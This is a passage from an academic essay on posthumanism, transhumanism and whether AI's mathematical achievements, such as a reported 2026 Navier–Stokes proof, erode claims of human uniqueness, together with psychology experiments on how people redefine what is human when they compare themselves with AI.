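In *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019), the philosopher Francesca Ferrando gives a systematic account of posthumanism that combines three positions. Post-humanism, in her narrower sense, denies that any single model of the human covers the many ways of being human. Post-anthropocentrism denies that humans stand above everything else, and post-dualism rejects dividing the world into opposed pairs such as mind and body. Haraway holds all three positions, whether or not she calls herself a posthumanist. Mazlish attacked one dualism, between humans and machines, and one claim of human superiority, but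 he went on writing about "man" as if the word had a single meaning.

The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), uses "posthuman" for a view of the self that she thinks many people have already adopted. On this view there is no absolute line between an organism and a cybernetic mechanism, and the body is the first prosthesis a person learns to use. This closely resembles Mazlish's view. Hayles thinks the posthuman view went wrong when scientists began to treat information as something without a body, but she does not want to return to the older picture of an independent, rational individual.

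Hayles begins with the 1950 paper in which Turing introduced his test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to work out which is which. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes one of the parts. Hayles argues that this arrangement turned intelligence into the manipulation of symbols and removed the body from consideration. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, considered the version with the man and woman a red herring, because gender depends on facts that are not sequences of symbols. Hayles replies that Turing presented the two cases as parallel. She reads the test as separating the body at the keyboard from the one the words on the screen represent, which raises doubts about who is thinking as well as what can think.

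In 1948, Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener defined information as distinct from whatever carries it, and Hayles thinks their definition helped researchers leave the body out. People came to imagine that information could "circulate unchanged among different material substrates", a phrase of hers that appears in Techgnosis' *Virtual Bodies in Cybernetics, Literature, and Informatics*. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended this idea to people, proposing that a person is a pattern of information, which a computer could therefore hold. Hayles objects that thought depends "for its specificities on the embodied form enacting it".

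Her history is unfair to Turing in one respect. She says he argued that a machine's success in the imitation game would prove that machines can think, but he called that question too meaningless to discuss and proposed the game as a replacement for it. Her criticism of the later step is stronger. Engineers can send the same message by wire or by radio because they have decided in advance which features count as the message, and nobody has decided this for a mind. If hormones, posture and hunger shape how a person thinks, a copy without them is missing some of that person's thinking.

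A defender of Moravec could answer that a computer could simulate a body along with the brain. Hayles's wording allows for this. If the *specificities* of thought depend on the body, a mind in a different body would think differently, but it might still think. To rule out such minds altogether, she would need a further argument that a simulated body can't support thought as a living one does.

Her objection weakens Mazlish's argument only to a limited extent. His account of human origins is about bodies, since he held that tools, anatomy and mental life changed together. His claim that the same concepts explain people and machines is more vulnerable, because it is general only by ignoring what each is made of. But Wiener's torpedo has a body and steers through water, so even here Mazlish was not comparing patterns apart from bodies.

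Floridi is more vulnerable to Hayles's criticism. The driverless car and the woman with the navigation app count as the same sort of participant only at a level of abstraction that leaves out tiredness and fear, which Hayles wants to restore. Her criticism also applies directly to his phrase about the "intrinsically informational nature" of humans. But he never claimed that a mind could leave its body, and he expected future artificial companions only to imitate their dead owners.

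Hayles and Haraway later disagreed about which boundary needed attention. Csicsery-Ronay reports that Hayles thought Haraway, in turning to dogs, had overlooked the growth of networked "cognizing machines". Hayles expected that conscious human decisions would become only the small visible part of all decisions, and that machines would make most choices faster than people can follow.

### Transhumanism and the self that improves itself

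Hayles uses "posthuman" to describe how people already think of themselves, whereas transhumanists use it for a future being with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive. Bostrom (2014), in *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ*, defines transhumanism as a movement that holds people can and should use "applied reason" to fundamentally improve human life, especially by ending ageing and enhancing their intellectual, physical and psychological capacities.

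The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, traces transhumanism to Renaissance and Enlightenment humanism in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005). He quotes Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 imagined God telling man to be the "free and proud shaper of your own being". Condorcet later wondered whether medicine could extend life without a fixed limit. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom Bostrom credits with the word "transhumanism", hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Bostrom rejects Friedrich Nietzsche as a main ancestor and thinks the movement has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill, because it values individual liberty and the welfare of everyone.

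This history includes the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who made a claim very close to Mazlish's in the eighteenth century when he described man as "a collection of springs which wind each other up". Bostrom reasons that if human beings consist of matter that obeys ordinary physical laws, people should in principle be able to alter human nature as they alter other objects. Mazlish wanted people to accept their continuity with machines, while Bostrom treats it as a reason to think that engineers could improve people. To argue that engineers should do so, transhumanists rely instead on the humanist belief that a person is entitled to develop.

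Transhumanists would change nearly everything about the human body, but they keep the idea of an individual who owns it and chooses the changes. Posthumanists deny that such an independent individual ever existed. In 1985 Haraway described this individual as "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space", and she considered it the worst thing the cyborg could become. Bostrom nevertheless lists her among feminists who welcomed the liberating potential of biotechnology, quoting her line that she would "rather be a cyborg than a goddess". She did want women to use technology, but he leaves out her anger at the people who controlled it.

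The disagreement is partly about politics, and transhumanists differ in theirs. The early "extropians" around Max More were libertarians. James Hughes argued in 2004 for a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments make enhancements safe and available to all while individuals keep control of their own bodies. His programme addresses the complaint that only the rich would benefit, but it still depends on the self-contained individual that posthumanists object to.

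In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to equal humans within forty years, by 2028. He argues that humans once inherited almost everything through their genes but now also depend on a growing body of culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. Machines do more and more to maintain that culture. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he argues, culture will no longer need human biology, and DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec calls the result "postbiological" and describes a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny".

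This is hard to see as the improvement of human beings, but Moravec's motive was still partly humanist. He complained that when people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives, while hard-earned parts of their mental life are lost. He proposed moving the mind into a computer, and Weiss's *Posthuman Pleasures* describes the layer-by-layer transfer Moravec imagined. He thought the person would survive because a person is the process in the head and not "the machinery supporting that process".

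But Moravec also wrote that a mind aspiring to immortality "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside". After enough adaptation, the pattern that he equated with the person would be gone and the survivor would be more like a descendant, so his theory of identity undermines his remedy for death. Bostrom is more cautious. He reports that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive uploading, and that the movement does not depend on it.

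### What Mazlish recommended

Mazlish shared views with both groups. Like the posthumanists, he denied that a fixed boundary separates humans from machines. Like Moravec, he foresaw new species, including *Homo comboticus*. But Mazlish imagined changed humans living in partnership with machines, whereas Moravec forecast that machines would continue without humans.

Mazlish also recommended less than the transhumanists do. Juan Carlos Pérez Jiménez, who reviewed the Spanish edition in *La máquina o la vida*, reports that Mazlish ends the book by asking humanity to accept that tools and machines are inseparable from its evolving nature. Accepting this doesn't require anyone to alter their body, and the request fits the practical aim of his 1967 article. Pérez Jiménez reads him as a witness diagnosing a situation and warning of its risks. He also quotes Mazlish's remark that humans who create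 machines claim divine, or at least Promethean, qualities for themselves, which does not sound like simple approval.

However, the diagnosis makes it harder to object to the outcome. If people have always changed along with their tools, then *Homo comboticus* looks like the next stage of an old process, and resistance to it looks like wounded pride. Transhumanists at least say that their future is desirable and so have to defend it. Pérez Jiménez doubted the forecast because, he said, no machine could reproduce the human unconscious. This objection is awkward for the theory because it counts Freud among its precedents.

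### Moral regard and the people left out

Blurring the boundary between humans and machines does not settle who deserves moral regard. A thermostat is continuous with a person in that both use feedback, but we have no moral obligations to it. A being could also be utterly unlike humans and still be able to suffer. Transhumanists have an answer, since Bostrom says that they care about all humans and other sentient beings. This makes the capacity for experience the test, whether or not humans and machines differ in kind.

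Haraway's answer is less clear. She wants people to respond to other creatures with curiosity and respect, and she thinks they should ask other questions besides whether animals suffer, such as whether they can work or play. Csicsery-Ronay objects that "flourishing", the value she hopes to extend to humans, animals and newer entities, is too abstract to guide anyone who must sometimes kill. He also notices that her attention has moved towards living things, although she gave life no special rank in her work on the cyborg.

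A sentence in Haraway's own book supports him. Praising Derrida for taking his cat seriously, she writes that he knew he was in the presence of "someone, not of a machine reacting". She relies on the difference between organisms and machines when moral regard is at stake.

A defender of Haraway or Mazlish can still say that the old boundaries did harm by letting people skip questions such as whether animals feel pain. Anyone who was sure that animals were only machines had no reason to ask. Removing the boundary gives people a reason to ask, though it doesn't answer the question.

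Francis Fukuyama, an American political theorist, worries about the opposite danger. In Bostrom's summary, he holds that equal rights rest on an undefined "Factor X" that all humans share, and that enhancement could destroy it. But people already differ greatly in strength and intelligence and still have equal rights, so no one can tell whether a new drug or implant would threaten Factor X until Fukuyama defines it. His fear of violence between enhanced and unenhanced people doesn't depend on that theory and is harder to dismiss.

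The posthumanists' other main objection is that "the human" was never a single thing. Haraway lists those whom Western thinkers have set against "Man", including women, slaves, servants and noncitizens along with animals and machines. Freud's story of humanity's injured pride fits the people on this list badly, because they never held the central place that humanity is supposed to have lost. Hayles makes a similar point with Turing's life. He imagined judging a mind by its words alone, and then a court convicted him for homosexuality and ordered hormone treatment of his body.

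This counts against Mazlish's account of why people resist the claim that humans and machines differ in degree, though the claim itself could still be true of everyone. People may defend the boundary for reasons other than vanity. Those who have been treated as animals or tools have good cause to insist that they are neither. Haraway writes that when she takes animals seriously, listeners readily hear it as animalising people of colour. She proposes studying how different kinds of oppression interlock instead of treating them as equivalent.

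## Whether AI removes another claim to human uniqueness

Some abilities that used to distinguish humans from machines no longer do. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time, with its velocity becoming infinite. Mathematicians had long asked whether this could happen. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof is 166 pages long, and 616,000 lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean certify it.

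Only six months earlier, Klowden and Tao (2026) had written in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI. They had also warned that new advances might make anything they said outdated.

AI agents have now settled a deep mathematical problem, so it is no longer true that only humans can. The agents built on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years constructing similar breakdowns by hand for simpler equations, and Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy from a human programme of research. But mathematicians build on each other's work too. The episode fits Mazlish's picture of co-evolution quite well, since people made the machine and supplied the mathematics it started from.

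### Proof and understanding

Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, thinks such a proof supplies certainty without insight. He argues that for three centuries, some human had understood almost everything mathematicians certified. When he wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole OpenAI text. Humans could still explain earlier computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the strategy for proving the four-colour theorem themselves, then used a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs too long and complicated for anyone to follow in a lifetime.

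This worry about what mathematics is for is serious, but it concerns human readers. The fact that no person understands a proof does not show that the machine that wrote it understood nothing.

Gamburd describes two tests that address the question more directly. Timothy Gowers wants to see machines prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural with hindsight. A machine could pass this test, so it measures an ability rather than a permanent difference between machines and people. Peter Sarnak would give a machine no outside data or theory and ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. He expects it to fail, because the known proofs of such results rely on theories mathematicians have built up. But a person without those theories would almost certainly fail too. Sarnak's test would show how much a machine depends on inherited knowledge,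 as people also do.

### Arguments that a further blow has landed

Benjamin Bratton, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, added AI to Freud's list two years before OpenAI released its proof. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), he calls AI "a Copernican Trauma in the making". He argues that AI shows that intelligence, and perhaps even mind, is "not unique to the human condition", though he accepts that people dispute what these words mean.

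Bratton responds to the objection that people make machines, whereas Copernicus and Darwin described what was already there. He asks how far engineers have invented a technique and how far they have discovered a general property of intelligence, "one that was going to work eventually". In a lecture on the website of Antikythera, the research programme he directs, he distinguishes technologies that mainly change the world from those, such as telescopes, that mainly reveal how it works. On this view, a language model provides evidence about intelligence, much as a telescope provided evidence about the planets. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because two people watching a model solve a problem can agree on everything it does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, whereas two astronomers looking at Jupiter's moons could agree that they were moons.

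Bratton also sorts reactions to AI into the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He classes as denial the claims that AI is "just statistics" and that it cannot be intelligent without a body. He calls this a typology, not a diagnosis, and says each stage contains some truth. But calling an objection "denial" does not answer it, just as Freud's diagnosis did not answer his critics.

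Levin, Semenov and Gorsky (2025), in *Smart Learning in the 21st Century*, add a "Turing revolution" after Freud's and write that people are living through it now. They combine Floridi's idea that people are becoming connected informational organisms with the claim that the biological brain is no longer the only thing that can carry out intellectual activity. The second claim is close to Mazlish and contrary to Floridi, who denies that AI is intelligent. The paper also inserts a "Lobachevsky–Goedel revolution" before Turing's, for the discovery that humanity will never know the final truth about the world. Its subject is how children learn with computers, and it presents the sequence as background without arguing for it, so it is better evidence that Freud's list has become familiar than that a new revolution belongs on it.

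The psychiatrists Thomas Pollak and Hamilton Morrin and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan are more cautious. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), they cite Freud and Bratton but say only that AI "may represent another Copernican trauma". They use "philosophical vertigo" to mean a loosening of the criteria by which people decide what is real, what has a mind and whom to believe. They regard reported delusions involving chatbots as extreme cases of a much wider disorientation. They also suggest that coming to see AI as having a mind may disturb older people more than younger people, because older people grew up with a firmer distinction between persons and machines.

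The paper presents these as hypotheses. If they are right, AI is disorienting people, which would be a wound of the kind Freud described. But a convincing imitation of a mind could disorient people as much as a real one, so their disorientation does not show that the boundary between humans and machines has disappeared.

### The Copernican view and its rival

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao offer a calmer version of the idea that need not wound anyone. They suggest that people treated human intelligence as the centre of a cognitive universe and are now "discovering (or creating)" other planets. Human and artificial intelligence would then belong to the same "ontological category", or basic kind of thing, while differing in many ways. Klowden and Tao think people can go on caring most about human thought, just as they can put the Earth's problems first without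 believing that the Earth is special in physics.

This is very close to Mazlish's claim of continuity, but without his account of pride. Astronomers group the Earth with Mars because both orbit the Sun under the same laws. Klowden and Tao do not say what human and artificial intelligence share that would similarly justify grouping them. Earlier in the paper, they write that even if AI greatly helped mathematicians with deep conjectures, they would hesitate to call this "genuinely intelligent thought". That hesitation is hard to reconcile with putting both intelligences in one category.

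They contrast their view with one that gives human intellect an "ineffable special status", however well machines perform. They think people who hold that view apply a double standard, since humans also guess, rely on rote memory and have uneven abilities. They also warn that the view can become a "god of the gaps" philosophy. In theology, the phrase describes a God whom believers invoke only for what science has not yet explained. Here, human uniqueness would rest on a shrinking list of things that AI cannot do. Chess was on that list until computers mastered it, after which people largely stopped treating it as a test of intelligence.

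The warning applies fairly to people who keep replacing one supposedly unique human ability with another, but it has less force against those who never thought human standing depended on abilities.

### Arguments that a difference in kind remains

The Vatican takes a position of this sort in *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note from its departments for doctrine and culture. According to the note, engineers call a system intelligent when it performs tasks well, while human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body and relationships and is open to truth and to God. The Vatican accepts that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but denies that it can think. It also warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they do. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from being created in the image of God, so an unconscious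 patient has the same dignity as a mathematician.

No theorem that a machine proves can count against the Vatican's account of human dignity, but its denial that machines think is easier to challenge. If we can recognize thinking by what something can work out, the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against that denial. Otherwise, the Vatican needs another way to tell which things think. Readers who do not believe in God will need a different basis for human dignity. A reader could also accept everything the note teaches about humans and still hold that a machine capable of suffering would deserve some concern.

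In Bratton's summary, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the secular argument that intelligence can only be understood through embodied experience, and later critics concluded that AI cannot really be intelligent because it has no body. Bratton replies that people who say AI cannot write a great opera usually cannot write one either. This is a good answer to anyone who makes masterpieces the test of intelligence, but it does not address Dreyfus's argument about embodiment.

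Mathematics provides a better reply to Dreyfus. Klowden and Tao note that human mathematicians gain a great deal from visual and kinaesthetic intuition and from their familiarity with the physical world. OpenAI's agents have no such experience of their own, yet they produced the proof. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the agents learned from texts written by people with bodies. If so, a body is necessary for creating the tradition but not for every thinker who inherits it. Having bodies may still explain why humans think the way they do.

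An argument from consciousness is much older than computers. In a 2016 London Review of Books review of Jessica Riskin's history of automata, *The Restless Clock*, Steven Shapin recounts Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's thought experiment about a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a flour mill. A visitor who walked inside would see parts pushing and pulling one another but "never anything to explain a perception", and would not find consciousness in the machinery.

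A visitor to an enlarged brain would not find consciousness either, yet people with brains are conscious. Leibniz's thought experiment shows that nobody can detect consciousness by watching a mechanism work, whether it is made of neurons or gears. Leibniz did not use it to separate people from machines. Riskin reads him as holding that perception belonged to the substance of things and that nature was mechanical down to its smallest parts, which were all "full of life". Searle's view that consciousness depends on the chemistry of the brain would restore a difference in kind between people and machines only if somebody could show that no other material can produce it.

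The Navier–Stokes proof does not show whether the agents felt anything, because they could have written every line of it either way. Pollak and colleagues cite polling in which about 10 per cent of adults believed that AI is already conscious, but this measures only public opinion. Moral standing is also a separate matter from performance. People rightly care whether a newborn baby is in pain, even though it cannot prove a theorem.

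### Experiments on human uniqueness

Mazlish also claimed that people resist continuity with machines out of pride, and experiments can test parts of this claim. The best-known are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who worked together at Stanford. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes their method. Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic and language and remembering things, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others.

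Santoro and Monin then divided about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The researchers had also expected this group to rate the shared attributes lower, but it did not. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. They collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

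The result partly supports Mazlish. People who had read about AI put more emphasis on what sets humans apart from it. But they did not deny the likeness between humans and AI or decide that logic matters less, and the ratings do not show why the emphasis changed. A reader may emphasise love after an article about AI because of hurt pride, or simply because the article drew attention to a contrast. The experiments also measured opinions soon after reading, so they do not show a lasting change in anyone's idea of humanity.

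Something similar happens when people judge art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, people in Reddit art forums and critics writing for Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. Much else changed in those months, so the accompanying experiment is more informative. People who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture placed more importance on these criteria when they then rated a human-made one.

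*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) describes three experiments, with 920 participants in all, that found the drop Santoro and Monin had looked for. People who saw robots as having a lot of agency, roughly the ability to think and act for themselves, rated agency as less important to being human. In the second experiment, the drop was 0.42 on the rating scale. The researchers also measured "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that robots blur what is special about humans. Robots with more agency raised this feeling sharply, but the paper attributes only about 0.08 of the drop to it, or roughly a fifth, so wounded pride, if it is at work here, explains a small part of the change.

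The results may differ because these participants were thinking about one specific ability in robots, while Santoro and Monin's participants had read about AI in general. People can preserve a difference from machines by giving more importance to traits that machines lack or less to those they share with machines.

Feeling threatened does not always lead to rejection. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), some people watched a video arguing that robots could have conscious minds, and others one arguing that they could not. The first group saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, with an average rating of 5.06 against 4.08. Yet they also expected to be more comfortable in shops and restaurants with robot staff, and were more interested in a robot as a companion. Mazlish, by contrast, expected wounded pride to lead to distrust.

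Familiarity with AI may also affect how unique people think humans are. Pan, Xu and Ward, in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (2025), surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19. On a scale from 0 to 10, the adolescents gave humans an average of 8.41 for agency, the ability to plan and act on purpose, and gave AI 4.63. For the capacity to feel, the averages were 8.69 and 2.71. Each additional point on a five-point scale of AI use was associated with a gap that was 0.61 points narrower for agency and 0.79 points narrower for feeling. Heavier users rated AI higher, but their ratings of humans did not differ significantly from those of lighter users.

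The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether using AI changes people's views or whether people who already see AI as humanlike use it more. Its measure of uniqueness also has a limit that matters for Mazlish, because the researchers subtracted the score for AI from the score for humans and so treated the difference as one of degree. An adolescent who thinks that AI has no feelings can only express this by choosing zero.

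The gap between humans and AI could also shrink because people think less of humans. *AI-induced dehumanization* proposes, according to PsyPost, that people who meet emotionally capable AI mentally place it nearer to humans, and that this lowers their view of humans. The adolescent survey gives this theory mixed support. Heavy AI use was not associated with lower ratings of humans, but a general tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things was.

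Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports on a 2026 study by Nikolova and colleagues in the Netherlands and the United States. The researchers labelled creative output as the work of either AI or a human. People who saw the AI label found the task less meaningful and were less likely to offer a slogan. Freud might have called this a wound, but people may just see little point in doing what a machine can do easily. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought about human nature.

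### The same shift in the 1960s

Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on love, morality and relationships. Hong argues that a similar shift took place in the 1960s, when machines began to show intelligence and the supposed essence of humanity moved from intelligence to emotion. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that computer intelligence "has no emotional basis, and is shallowly motivated". Jacob Bronowski thought that a machine could learn to avoid an action because it had hit someone, since it could calculate the collision, but that only a person could avoid an action because it had embarrassed someone. Feeling is also the mark of being human in Philip K. Dick's novel about androids.

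Descartes, by contrast, had chosen reason as the defining human trait, and Monin points out that people stressed reason and language when they compared themselves with animals. People seem to choose this trait partly according to what they are comparing themselves with, which is a reason to distrust any such choice as a description of what humans are.

Hong relies on prominent writers and scientists rather than an experiment, and they may not have spoken for everyone. He links the shift towards ranking emotion above reason to fear of nuclear war as well as to computers. Strategists were calmly calculating tens of millions of deaths, and praising emotion was also a protest against them, so the praise can be explained without injured pride. Strategists such as Herman Kahn and Robert McNamara continued to rank reason above emotion, and Hong says that the shift needs more study. Some people who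 praised emotion also did not demote reason. New psychological theories described emotions as judgements about what is valuable or harmful, which made them part of thinking.

The appeal to feeling was also older than the computer. Shapin describes La Musicienne, an eighteenth-century mechanical organist whose chest rose and fell as she played. She seemed moved by her own music, and audiences were moved too. A critic who had not seen her insisted that no machine's face could express the passions, because that would require a soul.
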